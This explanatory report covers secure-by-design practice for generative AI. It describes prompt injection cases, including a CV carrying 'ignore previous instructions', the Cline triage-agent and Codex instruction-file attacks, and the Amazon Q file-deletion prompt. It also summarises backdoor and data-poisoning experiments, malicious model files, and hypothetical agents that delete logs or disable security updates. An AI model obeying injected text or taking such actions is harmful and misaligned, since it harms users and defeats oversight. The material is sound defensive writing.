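# Secure by Design for Generative AI and the Rise of Attacks on AI Agents

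## What secure by design means, and why language models complicate it

Secure by design means that a technology maker builds security into a product from the first design decision and takes responsibility for the result. It is meant to replace a familiar cycle in which a company ships a product, someone finds its flaws, and customers install the fixes at their own expense. A related idea, secure by default, means that a product arrives with its safest settings already on, at no extra charge, and customers who want less protection have to turn them off. In 2023, cyber security agencies began pressing software makers to adopt both ideas. Within months they applied them to the makers of AI systems, including generative AI, which produces new text, images or other material from patterns in its training data.

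Secure by design applies most directly to attacks that target an AI system or one of its components. These attacks are easy to confuse with criminals' use of AI against other targets, and with damage that AI systems do when no attacker is involved.

### From design principles to guidelines for AI

The technical ideas are about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) surveyed ways to protect stored information from unauthorised use or modification and set out design principles for systems that do so. Under the principle of least privilege, each user and program should have only the access its present task needs. Under complete mediation, a system should check every access, rather than check once and rely on that result afterwards. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least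 privilege had become a staple of practice, while complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive". AI agents make both neglected principles harder to follow, because agents are complicated and may act many times on a single grant of access.

The 2023 campaign was more about responsibility than technique. In April, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), two other US agencies and partners in six more countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), a guide based on three principles. Manufacturers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, so that the burden does not fall solely on the buyer. They should be transparent and accountable, for example by publishing complete records of their products' vulnerabilities, even though a long list looks bad. And senior executives must make the commitment, because they decide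 whether security ranks ahead of features and speed to market.

The agencies argued, without promising flawless products, that many vulnerabilities come from a small number of root causes, so a manufacturer that removes a cause at the design stage prevents every flaw it would have produced. The most characteristic flaw of language models does not fit this pattern, which causes most of the difficulty in applying secure by design to them.

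When the agencies revised the guide in October 2023, CISA (2023) announced that the guide's recommendations also applied to manufacturers of AI systems and models. Two of the agency's specialists, Lai and Spring, had already explained why in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argued that AI is a kind of software, so established practice comes first. An attacker who wants an image classifier to give a wrong answer can craft a deceptive image, but can also get the same result by breaking into the server that runs the classifier. Lai and Spring accepted that some problems specific to AI would remain, but thought these mattered mainly once the rest of the system was secure.

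Guidance for AI in particular followed in November 2023. NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published jointly with CISA, had the backing of 23 cyber security organisations by CISA's count. The guidelines divide the life of an AI system into four stages, with duties for the provider at each:

- **Secure design.** If an AI component can trigger actions, such as amending files, the provider restricts the actions open to it.
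- **Secure development.** The provider holds suppliers of models, data and code to the standard it applies to its other software.
- **Secure deployment.** The provider gives customers good audit logs at no extra charge, so that they can investigate an incident.
- **Secure operation and maintenance.** The provider treats a major update as a new version, because a change of data, model or prompt can change how the system behaves.

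These duties fall on the provider because users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely. The guidelines are not binding, though later standards and laws address some of the same issues. Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the American campaign, CISA's Secure by Design initiative, were leaving the government, a few months after a third senior adviser, Jack Cable.

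### One request through an agent

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It works from its context window, which is all the text it has before it at that moment, whoever wrote it. An LLM can only produce text on its own, so to have any other effect it needs tools, which are functions that read something or do something, such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment system. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. An agent is the whole system, in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, observes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "agent" has no settled definition.

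Suppose a user asks an email agent when a printing firm's invoice is due.

1. The harness assembles the context window: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's question.
2. The model outputs tokens that form a tool call, here a search of the mailbox for the printing firm's name.
3. The harness recognises the call, runs the search and adds the result, the full text of an email, to the context window.
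4. The model runs again on the longer text. If it outputs another tool call, the harness runs that too. If it outputs an answer, the harness shows it to the user.

By the second pass, the model's input contains text from at least three parties: the developer, the user and whoever sent the email. The sender has no account on the system and no permission to use it. Yet the sender's words are in the same token sequence as the developer's, and the next tool call depends on the whole sequence.

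Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text is in content, such as a web page or an email, that the model processes for someone else. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email whose hidden instructions lead the recipient's agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

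### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Computers have long run data as instructions by mistake, and software makers know how to prevent some forms of this error. The best-known form is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A shop's website might look up orders by inserting a visitor's input into a command: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders.

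Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it (`WHERE name = ?`) and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the command's structure before filling the blank, so it can treat the text only as a name, in this case one that matches nobody. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (CISA and FBI, 2024) presents this technique as secure by design because it eliminates an entire class of defect and a manufacturer can enforce it across all its code. The paper calls the alternative, screening user input for dangerous characters, brittle and hard to enforce at scale.

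In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. Many people who know web security assume they are the same kind of problem. One of his examples is a recruitment system that adds each candidate's CV to a developer's prompt, which tells an LLM to score whether the CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Although the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, it may act on the hidden text.

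This resembles the shop's website, but an LLM handles text differently from a database. A database executes instructions and stores or compares data. Because these are separate operations, a programmer can fix in advance which text is treated as instructions and which as data. An LLM performs the same operation on all text, which is to predict the next token from the text so far. A developer can put markers around the CV, or add a sentence saying that nothing inside it counts as an instruction, but these are just more tokens in the same sequence. They change the probabilities of what comes next but don't enforce the separation. David C takes the same view of detecting injected text and of training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, because both impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one.

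David C argues from how the technology works, not from measurements, and concludes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as programmers can SQL injection. A model that predicts next tokens could still ignore injected commands nearly every time, but no known mechanism guarantees that it will, as a parameterised query guarantees that a database won't treat input as commands. The missing guarantee matters because an attacker can rephrase and retry endlessly.

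The history of SQL injection is not encouraging either, although accounts of it differ. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and that a gradual move to better defaults has since made the flaw rare in websites. In 2024, CISA and the FBI called it a persistent defect in commercial software, twenty years after the MySQL database introduced the feature that can eliminate it. Attackers had just used the flaw in one file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. The accounts may differ partly because one covers websites and the other covers commercial products. In both, the software industry was very slow to apply an effective fix, and the makers of AI systems have no such fix.

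### Designing for a model that attackers can mislead

David C proposes regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the textbook case, a compiler, a program that translates code, has permission to write to a billing file that its users may not touch. A user names that file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler check whether the user who made the request may write to the file. David C calls an LLM inherently confusable because it has no dependable way to separate its owner's requests from a stranger's, so there is no corresponding fix.

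If nobody can guarantee the model's behaviour, secure by design means building the system around it to limit the harm a misled model can cause. The designer assumes that an attacker will at some point steer the model's output and works out what could follow. For an agent, David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore wants protection to rest mainly on deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary code enforces in the same way whatever the model has read. Training and detection are probabilistic controls, which stop attacks only some of the time but are worth adding. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would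 have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

If the recruitment model can only return a score, hidden text in a CV cannot make it send other candidates' details to anyone, but it can still raise the score. Code can check that the score is between 0 and 100, but not whether the candidate earned it. If the score alone decides who gets an interview, raising it is enough for the attack to succeed. The recruiter could have a person read the CVs before anything depends on the score, or accept some undeserved interviews. The recruiter could also do without the LLM, since, as David C argues, a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for one.

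Containment of this kind is an old idea. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper defines "confinement" as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. CISA's April 2023 guide also asked for defence in depth, so that the failure of one control does not compromise the whole system. A manufacturer facing SQL injection can remove the flaw and keep containment as a backup, but with prompt injection it has to rely mainly on containment. The NCSC has continued to recommend this approach. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to use oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an environment isolated from everything it does not need.

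### The 2026 guidance on agents, and a dispute about frameworks

By then the UK's NCSC had also joined five other agencies in publishing advice devoted to agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026. The other agencies were the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It sorts the risks into five kinds and illustrates each with a hypothetical scenario.

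| Kind of risk | What it concerns | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The builders made insecure choices during set-up | A customer-support agent relies on permissions from start-up, so an attacker who controls one outside component can reach account functions |
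| Behaviour | An agent acts in unexpected or harmful ways | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them |
| Structural | Links between agents, tools and the outside world spread failures | Agents accept one another's false outputs, and one of them selects a malicious tool that injects instructions |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents share in approving a payment, and fragmented logs hide the source of an error |

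The five kinds describe where a weakness lies, not five separate attacks. The agencies call the procurement case a confused deputy, but the patching agent is one too, because it uses permissions that the insider lacks. The customer-support agent fails for lack of complete mediation, one of the principles that Smith found neglected. Behaviour risks also include agents that go wrong without an attacker, such as one that disables security updates to maximise a server's uptime. The scenarios are hypothetical, so they do not show how often any of this happens.

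The agencies also argued that because AI systems are IT systems, organisations should manage AI security within established cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that agents pose a new class of challenges that existing frameworks "were not designed to address". Its example was the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which dates from 2014.

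The two positions are much closer in detail than these statements suggest. The Forum accepts that the NIST framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 remain relevant to infrastructure, and that conventional deterministic controls suit the environment in which an agent runs and the tools it can reach. It sees new problems mainly in the model and the harness, which fail in ways that are hard to predict. The agencies concede that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents. Both want least privilege, isolation, monitoring and human approval of consequential actions, so an organisation that followed either document would build much the same system.

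They do disagree on identity. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors list OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting one program access to another, among the frameworks to consider before adopting agents. The Forum objects that OAuth 2.0 and similar standards were designed for predictable applications and a single authenticated party, and that agents fit this description poorly.

The agencies and the Forum differ more widely on what to sacrifice when security and usefulness conflict. The agencies put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The Forum, whose members sell agents, treats restrictions as a trade-off for deployers to weigh, and says that developers, deployers, tool providers and users share responsibility for security. That is compatible with the 2023 principle that the burden should not fall solely on the customer, but the emphasis is different. The 2023 guidelines made providers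 responsible because users cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks, and someone deciding whether to let an email agent read a whole inbox has the same problem.

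## Protecting training data and model files

The NCSC recommends limiting what a misled model can do, which mainly defends against malicious text the model receives while in use. An attacker can also act earlier, by planting material in the training data or tampering with the finished model files. Protections for data and files are closer to ordinary software security, and some are much stronger than any available defence against prompt injection.

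### From collected text to a stored file

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model on a huge collection of text, largely from the public web. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations or tool calls. The developer then saves the weights and some configuration files, and either runs the model on its own servers or publishes the files for others to download.

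| Stage | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could steal |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Public web pages that the developer's crawler will copy | Private data, such as customer records |
| Pretraining | The training code, or weights saved along the way | Partly trained weights |
| Fine-tuning | Examples from contractors or outside data sets | The examples and the tuned weights |
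| Storing and publishing | The weights or configuration files, or the whole model, swapped for another | The finished weights, if the developer keeps them private |

In the NIST publication *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) observe that AI blurs the usual boundary between code and data. A developer can review source code and rebuild a program from it, but a model's weights exist only after training, and some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

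### Data poisoning and the 2025 experiment

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model works normally without the trigger, so the developer's tests will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights and is present in every copy of them, whereas prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context window.

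Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. As is usual, the larger models got more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

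Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

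The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

Poisoning a large model takes far fewer documents if the number needed is fixed than if it grows with the training data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier research, that would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, assuming the same average document length. A developer would then become safer just by training on more text. If 250 documents are enough for either model, more text gives no protection, and collecting it from more places gives the attacker more openings. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models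 learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data.

Researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

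The pretraining result has clear limits. The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because it is easy to measure without further training, but gibberish is a nuisance rather than a dangerous behaviour. Thirteen billion parameters is modest for a commercial model. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, though further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor in a side experiment. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, which an outsider cannot do.

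### What later experiments confirm and qualify

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is for an outsider to get text into pretraining data by posting comments on web pages. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages to avoid spamming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to discard low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

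At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 successes, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Spammers with automated tools can manage that. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the 2025 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a further test, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

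A more worrying possibility is that poisoned web text could make an agent do something harmful. To test this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on a target's machine, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there.

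The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. Without the trigger it almost never did, and its scores on ordinary tasks did not reveal the backdoor. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Sample conversations showing the behaviour reached only 3.2%, and a filter could spot them more easily.

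This answers one doubt about the 2025 experiment, since the backdoor survived realistic clean training. But it took far more poisoned documents, because a 0.1% share was about 500,000 here. With 2,500, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, though that was a single training run with a weaker trigger, a string of rare characters. Training a model to take harmful actions may therefore require many more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also did not vary the amount of clean text, so they did not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed for a harmful action is fixed.

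The evidence on model size is mixed. In the agent experiment, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over another. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The planted behaviours differed and the model sizes barely overlapped, so neither result establishes what happens in a commercial model many times larger.

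Other fine-tuning tests confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended to fire without its trigger, which exposed it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise an existing model. Five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 96% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

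Developers therefore cannot rely on clean data to offset poisoned documents, and have to control what enters the training set. They could close the route that Graf and colleagues studied by dropping readers' comments during text extraction, or by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Filtering by content is harder, because it must catch nearly every poisoned document and the most effective ones in the agent experiment looked like normal technical writing. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is a more practical defence, since nobody can guarantee clean data.

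### Model files that run code or carry instructions

Poisoning changes what a model learns. An attacker can also put malicious code in the model file without changing what the model learns. In some cases, this code runs before the model produces any output.

Many model files use pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and one of those instructions calls a function named in the file. A legitimate file uses this instruction to rebuild data such as a table of numbers, but a malicious file can use it to run an operating system command while the file loads. NCSC's 2023 guidelines therefore tell developers to treat other people's models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation.

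Like SQL injection, this flaw lets a computer run data as instructions, and it too has a complete fix. The safetensors format holds only the weights and a header that describes them, and it has no way to specify a function call. Its loader also rejects any file that the declared weights do not fill exactly, so an attacker cannot append a hidden program. A developer who accepts only safetensors files eliminates this kind of flaw instead of having to look for it in each download.

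Scanning pickle files is a poor substitute. Scanners commonly look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and *PickleBall* reports getting malicious files past them with a function missing from the list. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that scanners also read files with different code from the libraries that load them, so a file can confuse the scanner and still load. *DITTO* (2026) describes seven test files that got past existing scanners this way and ran their code when loaded.

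A safe format for the weights does not make the whole download safe, as a case from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, illustrates. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories there on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models. They were in GGUF, a format popular for running models on one's own computer. GGUF loaders read the weights from stated positions and ignore anything after them. The largest campaign worked in three steps:

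1. The attacker published two working models with a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely hidden after the weights. One copy was compressed, so antivirus software did not recognise it.
2. Days later, the attacker changed the models' chat templates. A chat template is a small program, stored with the model, that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. The new version added an instruction, invisible to the user, to begin every answer with a certain command.
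3. A user who copied that command and ran it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

In the other campaign, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction, which told any agent able to run commands to download and run a script. This is prompt injection in which the model's own files supply the attacker's text. Models in the safer safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so using that format does not prevent this attack.

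The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün notes that this figure does not count people, although his title uses the word "victims", and that a download did no harm until a user or an agent ran the command. Hugging Face then blocked the models, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026).

Attackers can also use a model's configuration files to run malicious code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to the attacker's own Python files. If someone loaded the model with a setting that allows code from the repository to run, those files would run before the program read any weights. A second model from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning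 for it. Hugging Face disabled all the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Signing a model and listing its components

A user who downloads a model needs to know who made it and whether anyone has altered it since. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, runs a project that provides digital signatures for this purpose, because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that puts it to use. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, released its first full version in April 2025. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describe the procedure:

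1. The maker's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different one.
2. The software writes each file's location and hash into a list called a manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest, either with a private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online identity such as a company account.
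4. The user's software recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
5. The software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the maker the user expected.

The last check matters because anyone can sign a model. The attacker behind the two models with the hidden Windows program could have signed them, changed the chat templates and signed them again, and every signature would have been valid. If a stranger had changed the templates of a reputable maker's signed model, the hashes would no longer have matched. A signature also means the user doesn't have to trust the website that hosts the files, which matters because AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

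A signature proves where the files came from and that they have not changed since they were signed, but not that they were safe to begin with. If a maker unknowingly trains a backdoor into a model by using poisoned data, its signature on that model will still be valid. Sharif, in a specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that signing model files covers neither the origin of the training data nor the model's outputs. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to data sets. This would show that nobody had altered a data set since its publisher signed it, but the data set could still include web pages with false or malicious content.

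Signatures work best alongside a component list, often called a bill of materials. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance with agencies in other countries, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and outside services. According to TechInformed, the guidance refers readers to CycloneDX, a standard format for these lists that has a version for machine learning.

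To build a list, an organisation records each component's name, version, source and hash, and which earlier model or data set it derives from. It marks entries of unknown origin, and updates the list whenever it retrains the model or replaces a part. When somebody reports a malicious model, the organisation can search for its hash and find every system that uses it or a model derived from it. The same list can cover code packages, which attackers also compromise. But the list's accuracy depends on whoever wrote it, and Sharif notes that CycloneDX and a similar format, SPDX, provide no cryptographic proof of what they record. Checking each component's signature or hash partly makes up for this.

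### What NIST SP 800-218A adds

NIST SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, brings many of these measures together. It supplements NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices such as reviewing code and fixing the causes of vulnerabilities. Most of the framework applies to AI unchanged, and the supplement adds six tasks, each with a suggested priority.

| New task | What the developer does | Priority |
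|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Monitors development systems continuously for suspicious activity | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protects training, testing and fine-tuning data from unauthorised access and changes | High |
| PS.1.3 | Protects weights and configuration settings in the same way | High |
| PW.3.1 | Analyses data for poisoning and tampering before using it | High |
| PW.3.2 | Tracks where data came from and records which data have no known origin | Medium |
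| PW.3.3 | Includes adversarial samples, such as known attacks, in training and test data | Medium |

The supplement also adapts existing tasks. A developer should sign models and any later changes to them, retest a model after retraining it, and decide in advance when to stop using a model and return to an earlier version. The last step matters because removing poison from a model may require retraining it at great expense.

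Later evidence suggests that some of the supplement's priorities are wrong. Booth and colleagues give high priority to scanning models for malware and backdoors, but list safer file formats only as something to "consider" under a low-priority task. Researchers have since bypassed the scanners repeatedly, while a safe format prevents the pickle attack entirely. A file scanner also cannot find a backdoor that exists only as a pattern in the weights. The supplement is voluntary and offered as a starting point, so developers can reverse these priorities.

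### Keeping weights from being stolen

A company's private model weights are worth stealing because whoever copies the file has the model itself. A thief can run it without the company's monitoring or usage limits, remove its safety training, and practise attacks on it unobserved. The company cannot get the copy back. If a model's weights are already public, the only concern is tampering.

Booth and colleagues recommend storing weights separately from training data and applying least privilege to both. People and programs should have only indirect access to the weights, so that they can send the model an input and receive its output but cannot read the file. Developers should also consider barring all human access to the weights. For the most valuable models, the options include encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve an action, and keeping the weights on machines with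 no outside connection. Hashes and signatures reveal that someone has changed a file, but they don't detect or prevent copying.

These measures are harder to keep up once a model is in use. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that server may be able to copy them. A model that serves customers over the internet also cannot be fully disconnected from it. NIST SP 800-218A does not cover deployment and operation, but NCSC's guidelines do, and they recommend that providers protect both the model and the infrastructure it runs on.

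## Coding agents and outside code in the build process

A product also contains code packages written by strangers, and the process that assembles the product increasingly relies on agents. In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes roughly half of the code in their products, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The agents that write this code read text from outsiders and often work close to the passwords and keys that control what the company publishes.

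### How a bug report becomes a release

Suppose a small company makes an extension for a code editor and keeps the code in a repository on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

1. A user opens an issue, which is a public bug report. A triage agent reads it, looks through the code and replies.
2. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent runs on the developer's computer, where it edits files, runs tests and installs packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.
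3. The developer submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change to the repository. Outsiders can submit these too. A review agent comments on the change, and someone merges it into the main code.
4. Automated jobs build and test the code. To save time, they keep downloaded packages in a shared cache.
5. A release job publishes the new version to an extension marketplace, and many users' editors install it automatically.

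| Part of the process | What outsiders can put in | What an attacker could steal or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | The title and text of any issue | The key that pays for the model, and whatever the job can reach |
| Coding agent on a developer's computer | Instruction files, packages, extensions and web pages | The developer's GitHub login, cloud passwords and private keys |
| Review of pull requests | Code, comments and descriptions | The repository's secrets, if the job runs with its full privileges |
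| Build and test jobs | Packages and cached files | Access tokens for the repository and cloud services |
| Release job | Anything the earlier steps let through | Publishing tokens and signing keys |

An attacker usually gets in near the top of this table and tries to gain the publishing rights at the bottom, because one malicious release can reach every user.

### Instructions in bug reports and project files

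Attackers could go from the top of the table to the bottom at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a triage agent, based on Anthropic's model Claude, to its own repository. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the agent could run shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. The triage job inserted the issue's title into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the title. In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw and testing it on a copy of the repository, where the agent ran his commands every time.

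The triage job could only read the repository and had no publishing tokens, but it shared a cache with the job that published a test version every night. An attacker running commands in the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, then replace them with tampered files. The nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens, which could publish the main product as well as the test version.

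Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and replaced its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated program. The release was available for about eight hours, and Rescana (2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads. This did little harm because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but whoever held the token could have published malware. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache around the start of February, though he could not confirm that they got in through the triage agent.

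Cline concluded that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Automated jobs had this weakness before they contained agents. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces several attacks to jobs that handled code from outsiders while running with a repository's full privileges. When a job contains an agent, the attacker no longer needs a programming error in the job, because instructions in ordinary prose can be enough.

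Coding agents on developers' computers also read instruction files, which developers leave in project folders to explain how the agent should work. anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Forever Security described a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's agent Codex to change its own settings, connect to a tool server the attacker had chosen and install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's software blocked the package.

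Codex follows instruction files only in folders it trusts, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. A website can put a file in that folder without the user clicking anything. In the firm's tests, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed its settings in about half the tests when given a similar file that the researchers wrote for it. The researchers argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch, since the agents are designed to follow instruction files.

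Asking users to approve commands helps only if every risky command requires approval. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that a malicious file could lead the company's coding tools to run some common commands without confirmation, and that invisible characters could hide those commands from the user.

### Compromised packages and extensions

An attacker can also tamper with software that developers already trust. In July 2025 someone did this to the extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. The attacker used an access token from the project's build settings that had broader permissions than it needed, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). They used the token to add malicious code to the repository,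 and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the code contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Only a syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0.

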